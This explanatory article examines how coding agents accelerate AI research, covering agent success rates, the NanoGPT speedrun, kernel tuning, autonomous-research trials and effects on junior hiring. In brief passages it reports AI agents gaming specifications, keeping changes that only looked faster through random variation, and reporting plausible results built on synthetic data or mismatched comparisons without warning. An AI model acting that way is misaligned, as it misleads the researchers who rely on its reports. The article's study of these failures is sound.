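Inference and serving code, which runs trained models and delivers their answers, has to be fast, reliable and compatible with a lot of existing software. Monitoring a training run mostly means reading measurements as they arrive and noticing problems. Agents at OpenAI are therefore more reliable at some of the chores around coding than at some of the hardest coding. In broader categories of work, they succeeded in 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks between August and October, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

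This widens the part of the job that agents can speed up. Checking a run several times a day takes up a researcher's time and also interrupts their other work. In the example week, handing agents some of the 24 hours spent outside coding would raise the limit on the overall speedup.

To calculate its September success rates, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was unclear. If failures are unclear more often than successes, the rates are too high. OpenAI also cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, Infobae reported. They may have learned to choose tasks that agents do well, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved, or they may have started delegating harder tasks, which would hide part of the improvement. OpenAI did find that people were delegating longer and more complex tasks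 over time, but this doesn't show how difficult the tasks were within each length category.

In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. That is a small group, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own gains. More concretely, TechRadar reported that testing experimental tools now takes one day instead of several.

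### Judgement as the scarce input

As agents take over more tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of the working day. In the example week, non-coding work goes from 60% of the job to 88% once coding is five times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, along with compute. Its staff used agents more in August than in January for every phase of research, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That suggests people still did most of the planning themselves, though the share probably understates how much agents contribute to decisions, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program.

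Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this idea into a model. Any task consists of many small decisions. Some are routine, so the agent can guess what the person wants. The rest are "novel", and the person has to make them. Liang writes the human effort H for a task of E decisions as

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where ν is the share of decisions that are novel, and the other three terms are the effort per decision of verifying the agent's output, correcting its errors and breaking the task into pieces. A task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better agents lower the numbers in the brackets, but human effort remains proportional to the size of the task unless all four fall to zero.

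In Liang's simulations, better agents leave people mainly with deciding what to do. In one, 30% of decisions are novel, and the agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. The person then spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a single novel decision. A much better agent that also catches 80% of its own errors removes nearly all the checking and correcting. The person's effort falls to 0.36 units per decision, of which 0.30 goes to specifying the novel decisions.

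The simulations only work out the consequences of Liang's assumptions, and he acknowledges that the proportional relationship follows from how he set up the model. The pace of research depends more on the size of the number in brackets than on the fact that it never reaches zero. In another simulation, an agent that can infer 99% of what the person wants needs only 0.06 units of human effort per decision, compared with 1.05 for an agent that can infer nothing. The same person could direct about 17 times as much work. Novelty, as Liang defines it, also depends as much on the agent as on the task, so a decision that one model can't predict may be routine for its successor.

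An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error in only 37% of cases. By Liang's formula, a person has to check its work every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80%. At 99.9% reliability, a check is needed only every 223 steps, so each extra "nine" reduces the number of checks about tenfold. Each nine takes about the same engineering effort, and Liang concludes from this that the need for checks falls only slowly, but his formula implies that it falls quickly.

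Judgement could still be the last skill that agents can readily supply, because it is hard to test automatically. Liang expects agents to do best where a computer can check their answers. Given a set of tests, an agent can try to design a new algorithm and correct its mistakes until the algorithm works. No such test exists for whether a research question is interesting, or whether the evidence is strong enough to settle it. Liang says the development most likely to prove his model wrong is agents that learn during a task, because fewer decisions would be novel to them as they went along.

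### Two research projects without human help

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to supply the judgement too. It used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agent couldn't look up the results. The agent received each paper's main research question but not its methods or findings. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, extra credit for chips, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

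The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found no clear principle behind the choice of data and experiments, and they found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents had more trouble pursuing ideas than coming up with them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that they proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, and that the reviewers found these proposals impressive. But the agents dismissed their own hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent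 and hours remaining, even though they could see their usage and had instructions to use the full budget.

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A researcher with good taste would have taken repeated rejection as a reason to gather better data or try something else.

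Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. The study covers only two papers, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

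The experiment tested complete delegation, whereas researchers at AI companies normally steer their agents. A person could have spotted the poor datasets on the first day and told the agent to start again, so the rejections are weak evidence of how much agents speed up a researcher who supervises them. The agent did finish the engineering, which suggests that the coding time in Amdahl's law can shrink to almost nothing in projects of this kind. OpenAI's 25% success rate for inference and serving code suggests that this doesn't yet apply to the large, shared systems inside an AI company.

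Writing a publishable paper may also take more judgement than much of the work that improves commercial models. Developers often want to know whether a change lowers a model's error for the same amount of compute, which a computer can measure. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat expert humans at automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Judgement would be less scarce in a company that could turn most of its research into such tasks. But somebody still has to choose what to measure and decide whether a gain in a small model is likely to carry over to a large one.

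The people who build the models describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers, who work on the first and longest stage of training, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, Infobae reported. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The researchers were relying on memory and may overrate their own part, but their accounts suggest that Codex's role in developing pre-training ideas grew within a few months.

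### Whether more experiments improve research taste

People acquire research taste largely by predicting what an experiment will show and finding out whether they were right. If faster coding lets them run more experiments, they get this feedback more often, and their taste should improve faster. Those who argue that judgement will hold back progress often treat taste as fixed. A forecast in which taste improves only when AI models improve would also leave out this effect.

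The two gains would multiply. Suppose a researcher used to run 20 experiments a year, two of which led to an improvement, and can run 30 with agents. If the extra practice also raises the success rate from 10% to 12%, improvements go from 2 a year to 3.6. That is an 80% increase, compared with 50% from the additional experiments alone.

How much people learn from each experiment is less certain. A researcher who spends two days finding out why a model won't train may come away understanding it better. If an agent fixes the problem in ten minutes, the researcher saves time but may not gain that understanding. The extra experiments will often be ones that weren't worth programming before, and many will be small variations of one another. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, ten of them teach little more than one.

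The most useful feedback also arrives slowly. Small experiments can be misleading about large models, so a researcher who gets quick results from small experiments may become very good at predicting only those. Learning which ideas work at full scale requires full-scale runs, and agents can't speed those up much by writing the code faster. How quickly this part of a researcher's taste improves would therefore depend mainly on compute.

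Agents could also learn from these experiments, particularly if companies train new models on records of which ideas worked. For now, OpenAI's staff generally believe that they are better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. iXBT reported that one pre-training researcher who shares that view told the company he was not at all confident it would stay true for long. If agents do catch up soon, running more experiments would matter more for producing examples that teach models to replace human judgement than for improving that judgement.

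## Building and speeding up neural networks

Before a team can train a new kind of neural network, someone has to turn the design into a program. Coding agents can write that program sooner, which shortens the wait between an idea and its first test. They can also write a program that runs faster, so the same chips can do more training or run more experiments.

### Writing code faster and making code run faster

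Suppose a team needs five days to program an experiment and ten days to train the model. Its chips are always busy and complete 100 of these training runs a month. The table shows what happens if an agent cuts the programming to one day, and what happens if it makes the training script run 1.5 times faster.

| | Programming | Training | From idea to result | Runs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
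| Without agents | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days | 100 |
| Code written faster | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days | 100 |
| Code that runs faster | 5 days | 6.7 days | 11.7 days | 150 |
| Both | 1 day | 6.7 days | 7.7 days | 150 |

Either change alone brings the result forward by three or four days. But writing code faster adds no runs here, because the chips were already busy. Code that runs 1.5 times faster lets the same chips complete 50% more runs, as buying 50% more chips would. The team could instead keep the number of runs the same and use 1.5 times as much computation in each.

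A training script can also finish sooner because a better training method lets the model learn the same thing with fewer calculations. Estimates of progress often combine this gain with the gain from faster code. For example, the estimate that training GPT-2 became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026 compares training times on the same hardware, so it includes gains from getting chips to calculate faster, for instance by storing numbers with fewer digits (METR, 2026). The number of calculations needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of roughly 27 to 41, which would leave a factor of about 17 to 26 for getting more calculations per second out of the chips. For this small model, faster-running code seems to have mattered almost as much as better methods.

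### From a design to a working network

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows in detail what this work involves. Contestants train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy, as fast as they can, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They publish the code for every record.

Some of the work is model code, which defines the network's layers and the calculations in each one. Adding a known technique may take little more than switching to a new library. One record's 30% speed-up came mainly from adopting FlexAttention, a library for the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. Inventing a technique is harder. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest with small images, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training, while Anthropic's Fable contributed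 new ideas. Fable also led at specification gaming, which means satisfying the rules of a task in a way their designers didn't intend, so somebody has to check that a faster program still does the same job.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also write code for distributed training, which splits the weights, data and calculations across many chips and coordinates them. Mistakes may appear only at scale, as a crash or as chips left idle, waiting for data from others. Agents can be very good at tracing such faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Agents are less reliable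 at setting up a large run, and OpenAI's agents succeed at this about a third of the time.

Model code relies on lower-level programs called kernels. Chips spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory, and a programmer can reduce this movement by "fusing" two operations into one kernel, so that the chip doesn't store the intermediate result and read it back. Locus, an agent from Intology, contributed to a NanoGPT record with a fused kernel for calculating the model's error. Aster, from Aster Lab, contributed to another record by improving how a kernel reads memory.

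Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in 2025, has also sped up kernels. It has a language model propose many versions of a program, tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. Kernels suit this approach because a computer can check that a new version gives the right numbers and measure how long it takes. But people tend to publish successes, and METR (2026) points out that the size of such contributions is hard to compare with what human effort achieves.

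Amdahl's law also limits the gains from faster kernels. If a kernel takes up 20% of the training time, making it twice as fast makes the whole run only 1.11 times as fast. To make a script run 1.5 times as fast, an agent usually has to improve several parts of it.

Bugs in this kind of code can be hard to notice. Neural networks use numbers with few digits, so rounding errors can build up until training fails. A milder error may let the model keep learning slightly less well, and the team may wrongly conclude that the idea it was testing was bad. Station, an agent from Dualverse AI, found that the compiled NanoGPT program had ignored one of its settings for months without any of the human contestants noticing. Agents can check far more of these details than a person has the patience to check.

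### Reproducing published results

A team needs a working version of the old method to tell whether a new one helps, so engineers also spend time reproducing published results. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a paper's results when given its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Reproduction is harder when the published code is incomplete or doesn't match the paper.

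In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had Claude Code try to improve eleven published algorithms from fields including image segmentation and molecular simulation. For each paper, the agent chose a measure and a dataset, reproduced the published result, and then had up to 20 attempts to beat it. The agent reported improvements on all eleven, each within a working day. One program became 193 times faster. In computational physics, the agent removed a slow step after finding that the original code solved a harder problem than necessary.

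These results are preliminary, because Suwannik accepted the agent's reports without auditing the code or running it separately. Some comparisons were also unequal. The simulator behind a network-security method was proprietary, so the agent built a simplified substitute and compared its results on 50 test networks with the paper's results on 200. In another case, the agent compared its program with a classical method rather than the paper's proposed method, though the classical method performed better on that dataset. At times the agent misidentified dataset files or used synthetic data, and reported plausible results without any warning.

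An agent can therefore produce a working baseline quickly, but a wrong baseline makes every later comparison misleading. The study also favoured code that ran within 30 seconds, so the agent could try many versions. Someone trying to improve the training of a large model gets far fewer attempts.

### Rough code and well-tuned code

Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

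The test shows how quickly agents have improved at this kind of work, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is. A 52-fold gain on a company's main training code would equal having 52 times as many chips for that work. Such a gain is very unlikely because engineers have already spent years removing waste from that code. The human comparison also covers only one working day, so it doesn't show how far a team would get in a month.

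In a contest to speed up NanoGPT's training, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used Claude Code to help classify each record by the source of its main idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speed-up. Most of the first 20 records applied known techniques and only one came from an invention, compared with a third of the later records.

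A team that starts with rough code can therefore gain a lot just by applying published techniques, which agents can do quickly because they have read the literature. A leading AI company has presumably used most of those techniques already, so further gains in its code depend more on new ideas.

By April 2026, the contest's official history credited AI agents with four records, sharing the credit for each with a person. Besides the kernel work and Station's contribution, these included a change to distributed training by an agent from Hiverge AI. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep new idea, but cautioned that the four look much like a random sample of recent human records. It also noted that nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used.

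In July, METR published a more direct test of what agents can add to well-tuned code. It ran six trials with different models, each starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, and let the agents work without human help. To estimate how much effort the same progress takes humans, it interviewed two prolific contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind past records. Both methods suggested that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that most of that time goes into ideas that don't work.

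METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. After spending more than $10,000 on the agents, METR put their horizons between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, even the best agent was better value than a person for only about the first 1%.

These estimates are rough, especially the one for human work, which leaves out the cost of the chips people use. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted some of that money. But it doesn't expect a more efficient set-up to change the horizons dramatically or raise the maximum speed-up.

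Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. The models had kept changes that looked good only because training times vary randomly between runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

More runs can separate real gains from luck, but they take more chip time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which Codex and Claude Code tried to reduce the number of training steps, mainly by changing the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. The agents used around 14,000 hours of chip time on about 10,000 runs. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In another test,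 Prime Intellect counts an improvement only if it holds on average over eight runs with random starting points the agent can't choose.

If a 2% saving carried over to larger models, it would make up for an initial 14,000 chip-hours once a company had used 700,000 for training with the new method. A company that trains very large models would easily reach that point, but a university group might never do so. The same improvement can therefore be far more useful to the organisations that already have the most chips.

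### People and agents working together

METR's NanoGPT test and the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues both measured agents working alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of a method for measuring what people and agents achieve together. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

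This design avoids some of the problems that spoiled METR's second trial of coding speed. Everyone gets an AI model, so nobody has to agree to work without one. Participants can't hold back tasks because METR sets the task. METR also counts only active human time, so it doesn't have to decide how to treat the hours when an agent runs by itself.

The pilot compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made people twice as fast at this task, for example, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but the pilot didn't measure the speedup from Opus 4.6.

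The factor of 1.8 also measures how quickly people improved the script, not how much faster it became. When most of the easy gains come early, people with the better model may reach a given speed in half the time and still finish the day with a script only slightly faster than the others'. The result comes from a single task in a pilot that METR published as an unpolished note, so it may not carry over to other research code.

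### How long the gains last

Making a script 1.5 times faster raises the number of runs from 100 to 150 a month, and it stays there unless somebody finds another speed-up. Engineers can remove each piece of waste only once, and no kernel can make a chip exceed its maximum speed.

METR uses an "apple-picking" model to describe the limit on what agents can improve. An agent can find only some of the possible improvements, much as a person without a ladder can reach only the low apples. Once it has found those, running it again for the same money won't produce the same gain. This would explain why agents beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. A more capable AI model can find more improvements, so each new release may bring another round of gains on code that earlier agents couldn't improve.

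The gains are only partly one-off for other reasons too. A new chip or network design usually needs new kernels, and the first versions tend to be slow. If agents can tune them in days instead of months, a company gets good performance from its new hardware sooner every time it upgrades. Improvements to training methods also have no fixed limit like the one a chip's maximum speed puts on kernels. In NanoGPT, the human effort behind each successful contribution seems to have stayed fairly stable since January 2025, which surprised METR because it would have expected later improvements to take more effort.

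An improvement also has to work on models far larger than the one in the test. NanoGPT's model has 124 million weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Muon, an optimizer invented for the contest, later helped train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Other ideas may work only on small models. Still others, such as the Transformer, help more on larger models, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that efficiency gains from new algorithms tend to grow with scale.

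Anthropic had agents look for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Reliably testing a new way to train a leading model may cost millions of dollars in compute. Code that only speeds up existing calculations is easier to test, because engineers can time it on the real chips and compare its output with the old version's without completing a training run. METR also expects some improvements in post-training (the later stages of training) and in inference to be cheap to test. Faster inference would help research too, because the agents run on chips that could otherwise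 train models. But writing inference code is one of the tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeed least often, so people probably still have to do much of that work.

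## Who works on AI when coding gets easier

Besides giving existing researchers better tools, easier coding could change how many people work on AI and what they know. A biologist who never learned to program could test an idea about training data, a web developer could move into AI research, and a company could buy agent time instead of hiring new staff.

### Who joins and who doesn't get hired

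When people from other fields use agents to do machine-learning work, they add to the research workforce. They also know things the existing staff don't. A chemist, for example, can spot a wrong answer about a reaction that most AI researchers would accept.

Software engineers who move into AI research also enlarge the field, but the rest of the software industry loses them. Agents make the move easier because they can explain unfamiliar code and apply standard machine-learning techniques. If companies need fewer engineers to build ordinary software, more engineers will look for other work. But an engineer who can now build a whole product alone may prefer to start a company.

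Coding agents could lead companies to hire more people or fewer. Suppose a researcher would cost a company $500,000 a year and add work worth $400,000, so the company doesn't hire them. If agents raise the value of that work to $600,000, hiring the researcher becomes worthwhile. But if $100,000 of agent time can do most of the same work, the company is better off buying that instead. The workforce therefore grows if agents mainly make each person's work more valuable, and shrinks if they mainly do the work that new staff would have done.

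Several entrepreneurs said in early 2025 that they were hiring fewer developers because of agents, according to Transformer's *AI coding tools are quietly reshaping software development*, and one thought a team of three could probably do what used to take ten. Anthropic's president said Claude's help had led the company to rethink its hiring plans for that year. Agents can now cost as much as an employee's salary. At list prices and October's daily rate of use, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do.

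A company that runs agents instead of hiring ten people may get more research done than those ten would have, at least at first. But it loses the work that agents can't do, and the judgement that the new staff would have developed over several years.

### Directing an agent without a software job

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how well people from different occupations do with a coding agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts, inferred the person's occupation in about 70% of sessions, and judged whether people achieved their goals. A success counted as "verified" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit.

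In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Including partial successes, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they are used to delegating. They may also be more likely to tell Claude when it has succeeded, which counts as evidence of success.

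How well people understood the task affected their success more than their occupation did. The model rated their understanding from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert for stating exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and noticing the case it gets wrong. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, novices had a verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher.

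When something went wrong in a session, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts also got more work out of each instruction. Claude took about 12 actions in response to an expert's instruction and five in response to a novice's.

The small difference between intermediates and experts is encouraging for people entering AI research. A working knowledge of machine learning may be enough to use an agent well, and a software engineer could acquire it faster than deep expertise. A biologist may find it harder, because knowing biology doesn't help them judge whether a result comes from a better method or from test questions that leaked into the training data. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were similarly weak at judging evidence.

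The study is weaker evidence about people who can't code at all. It infers people's jobs, which don't show whether they can code, since plenty of physicists and economists have programmed for years. People outside software may also bring easier tasks, such as a short script for sorting contracts, and the comparison between occupations doesn't seem to adjust for this. Poor results could also partly cause low expertise ratings, because someone whose session goes badly may look like a novice when Claude has to correct them. Anthropic also can't see whether anybody used the code afterwards.

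The study also doesn't show how many of these people work on AI. Scientists were among the largest groups outside software, but the fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers, most of whom probably use Claude for their existing jobs.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

If companies are using agents instead of hiring new staff, the youngest workers in jobs that AI can do should be affected first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in US payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths where AI could do the most work and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups had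 started with 100 young workers, the first would have ended with 89 and the second with 110, so the first would have 19% fewer.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people rather than more of them leaving. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to assist their own work.

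By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* makes the change look larger by comparing the new figure with 13% a year earlier. The 13% came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT.

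Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the same ones that AI can help with, and software developers rank near the top on both measures. Taken alone, high exposure to either factor was associated with a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

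The timing supports them for the early part of the decline. The economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Daily Upside reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work.

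But the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, and it persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, partly using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. Brynjolfsson's team also tracks the number of young people in a job, while Lambert and Schindler track the junior share of new hires, and their data end in 2025, before many of the recent improvements in coding agents. The two causes may also be linked. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into standard digital tasks, which AI could then take over. Remote work probably explains much of the early fall, and AI may well have contributed more to the recent widening, but how much it contributed is very uncertain.

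*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US graduates. A large increase would strengthen the case against AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that employers' median hiring plans for the class of 2026 went from a 2.4% cut in the autumn survey to a 5.6% increase in the spring.

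These findings are compatible with the payroll data. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and goes into sales reduces the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment. Research by Anthropic found a similar pattern, according to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026). Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds find jobs in exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 14% compared with unexposed ones, while unemployment among exposed workers hasn't risen systematically.

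Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms how they expected AI to affect hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect, but on average they expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff, with a larger effect on beginners. Each manager also read a scenario with a lasting need for more staff, in which the work was randomly described as standardised or complex. Those who read about complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. If AI companies think the same way, they will cut jobs for people who mostly run routine experiments before jobs for people who help design experiments.

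### Has AI research gained people?

None of these studies follows people into AI research, so they can't show whether coding tools have enlarged it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer, reporting that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24% after ChatGPT's release, while demand for writing and translation fell sharply. But this measures how much work customers wanted. ChatGPT's success gave many companies a reason to want their own AI products, so demand could have risen just as much even if coding had become no easier.

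Growth in staff numbers at AI companies would be hard to interpret for a similar reason, because their revenue has grown so quickly that they could afford many more people anyway. Counts of conference submissions have the further problem that AI can help write the paper as well as the code, so submissions can rise without any new researchers or additional useful results.

A better test would follow people with no background in machine learning after they start using coding agents, and compare them with similar people who don't use them. If more of the first group later contributed to machine-learning projects, that would be evidence that the agents bring new people into the field. Researchers would still have to assess the quality of those contributions.

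### What extra people add

Suppose the research workforce does grow. Because of the parallelisation penalty, ten people rarely find ten times as much as one. A simple formula for research input that includes this penalty is

research input = s × N^λ

where N is the number of researchers and s is how fast each one works compared with before. The exponent λ is normally between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a larger penalty. If λ is 0.5, doubling the headcount multiplies research input by 2^0.5, or 1.41, while doubling everyone's speed multiplies it by 2.

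| λ | Research input after headcount doubles | Headcount needed to match a doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23× | 10.1× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 4× |
| 0.7 | 1.62× | 2.7× |
| 1 | 2× | 2× |

The value of 0.5 is only an assumption, but making researchers faster has an advantage over adding more of them for any λ below 1. Faster researchers don't need extra meetings, and they can use the result of one experiment to plan the next one sooner. With λ at 0.5, a company would need four times as many people to match making its current staff twice as fast.

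The formula also treats every researcher as equally productive, but new entrants are usually less productive. If a company with 1,000 researchers hires 200 people from other fields, each half as productive as the existing staff, it has the equivalent of 1,100 researchers, and the formula gives a 4.9% rise in research input. If each newcomer also takes up a tenth of an experienced colleague's time during training, the company loses the work of 20 researchers and the gain falls to 3.9%. Making the original staff 3.9% faster would have the same effect.

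Research would speed up by less, because the newcomers would share the same chips. Under the formula that Kwa took from Greenblatt, a 3.9% increase in labour input with no added compute would make research only about 2% faster. A fifth more people would therefore add very little in the first year compared with even a cautious estimate of what coding agents add for the people already there.

### Where new people could matter more

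If easier entry doubles the number of capable applicants for 100 posts, a company can hire better people without employing more of them. Raising the average quality of staff works more like increasing their speed than increasing headcount, so it avoids the parallelisation penalty. The benefit depends on whether the company can recognise good researchers who lack the usual background.

People with other expertise can also do work for which AI researchers are poorly qualified. For example, a company that builds practice environments for its models needs someone to decide what a good answer looks like in law, medicine or chemistry. If a lawyer can direct an agent to build such an environment, the company no longer needs an engineer to turn the lawyer's explanation into code. For now, the lawyer would often need help with the engineering, because OpenAI's agents usually fail at this task.

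Many groups outside the leading companies have few engineers, and an agent may let them take on projects that nobody there could have programmed before. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, developers who wrote little code gained the most from agents, at least in the number of commits. Early tools also helped junior developers more at work, raising their productivity by 40% and that of senior developers by only 7%, according to a study that Transformer cites.

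Work outside the leading companies can still help train large models, as the optimizer Muon did. But small groups usually can't afford to test an idea at full scale, so the benefit depends on a company with more chips noticing the idea. A few companies make most of the progress at the frontier and keep much of their work secret, so a newcomer elsewhere may spend months rediscovering something those companies already know.

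Small annual increases in the number of researchers also compound. If easier coding made the workforce grow by an extra 5% a year, it would be 63% larger after ten years than it would have been otherwise. With λ at 0.5 and newcomers who eventually become as productive as everyone else, research input would be 28% higher. That substantial gain would come too slowly to explain a jump in progress within a year or two.

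### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

Over a period that long, a fall in junior hiring would have the opposite effect. Rost and Stephany warn that firms may run short of experienced people if AI does the routine work that beginners learn from. AI companies would be especially vulnerable to such a shortage, because their senior researchers supply the taste and judgement that agents still lack.

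The shortage of senior researchers would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 500 of them. Each year a tenth leave, and 50 juniors who have trained for five years replace them. If companies cut junior hiring by a fifth, the number of seniors stays the same for the first five years, so companies would notice only the money they had saved. After that, only 40 new seniors arrive each year, and ten years after the cut there are about 459, or 8% fewer than before. If hiring never recovers, the number eventually falls to 400.

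Companies could avoid some of this loss by changing what beginners do. Rost and Stephany cite evidence that the remaining junior software jobs require more experience, problem solving and communication than before. A junior researcher who starts by choosing between experiments might develop judgement sooner than one who spends two years fixing scripts, if someone senior has time to explain which choices were bad. If remote work is the main reason junior hiring fell, better supervision could also reverse some of the fall. Lambert and Schindler are optimistic about this because companies can learn to manage remote beginners.

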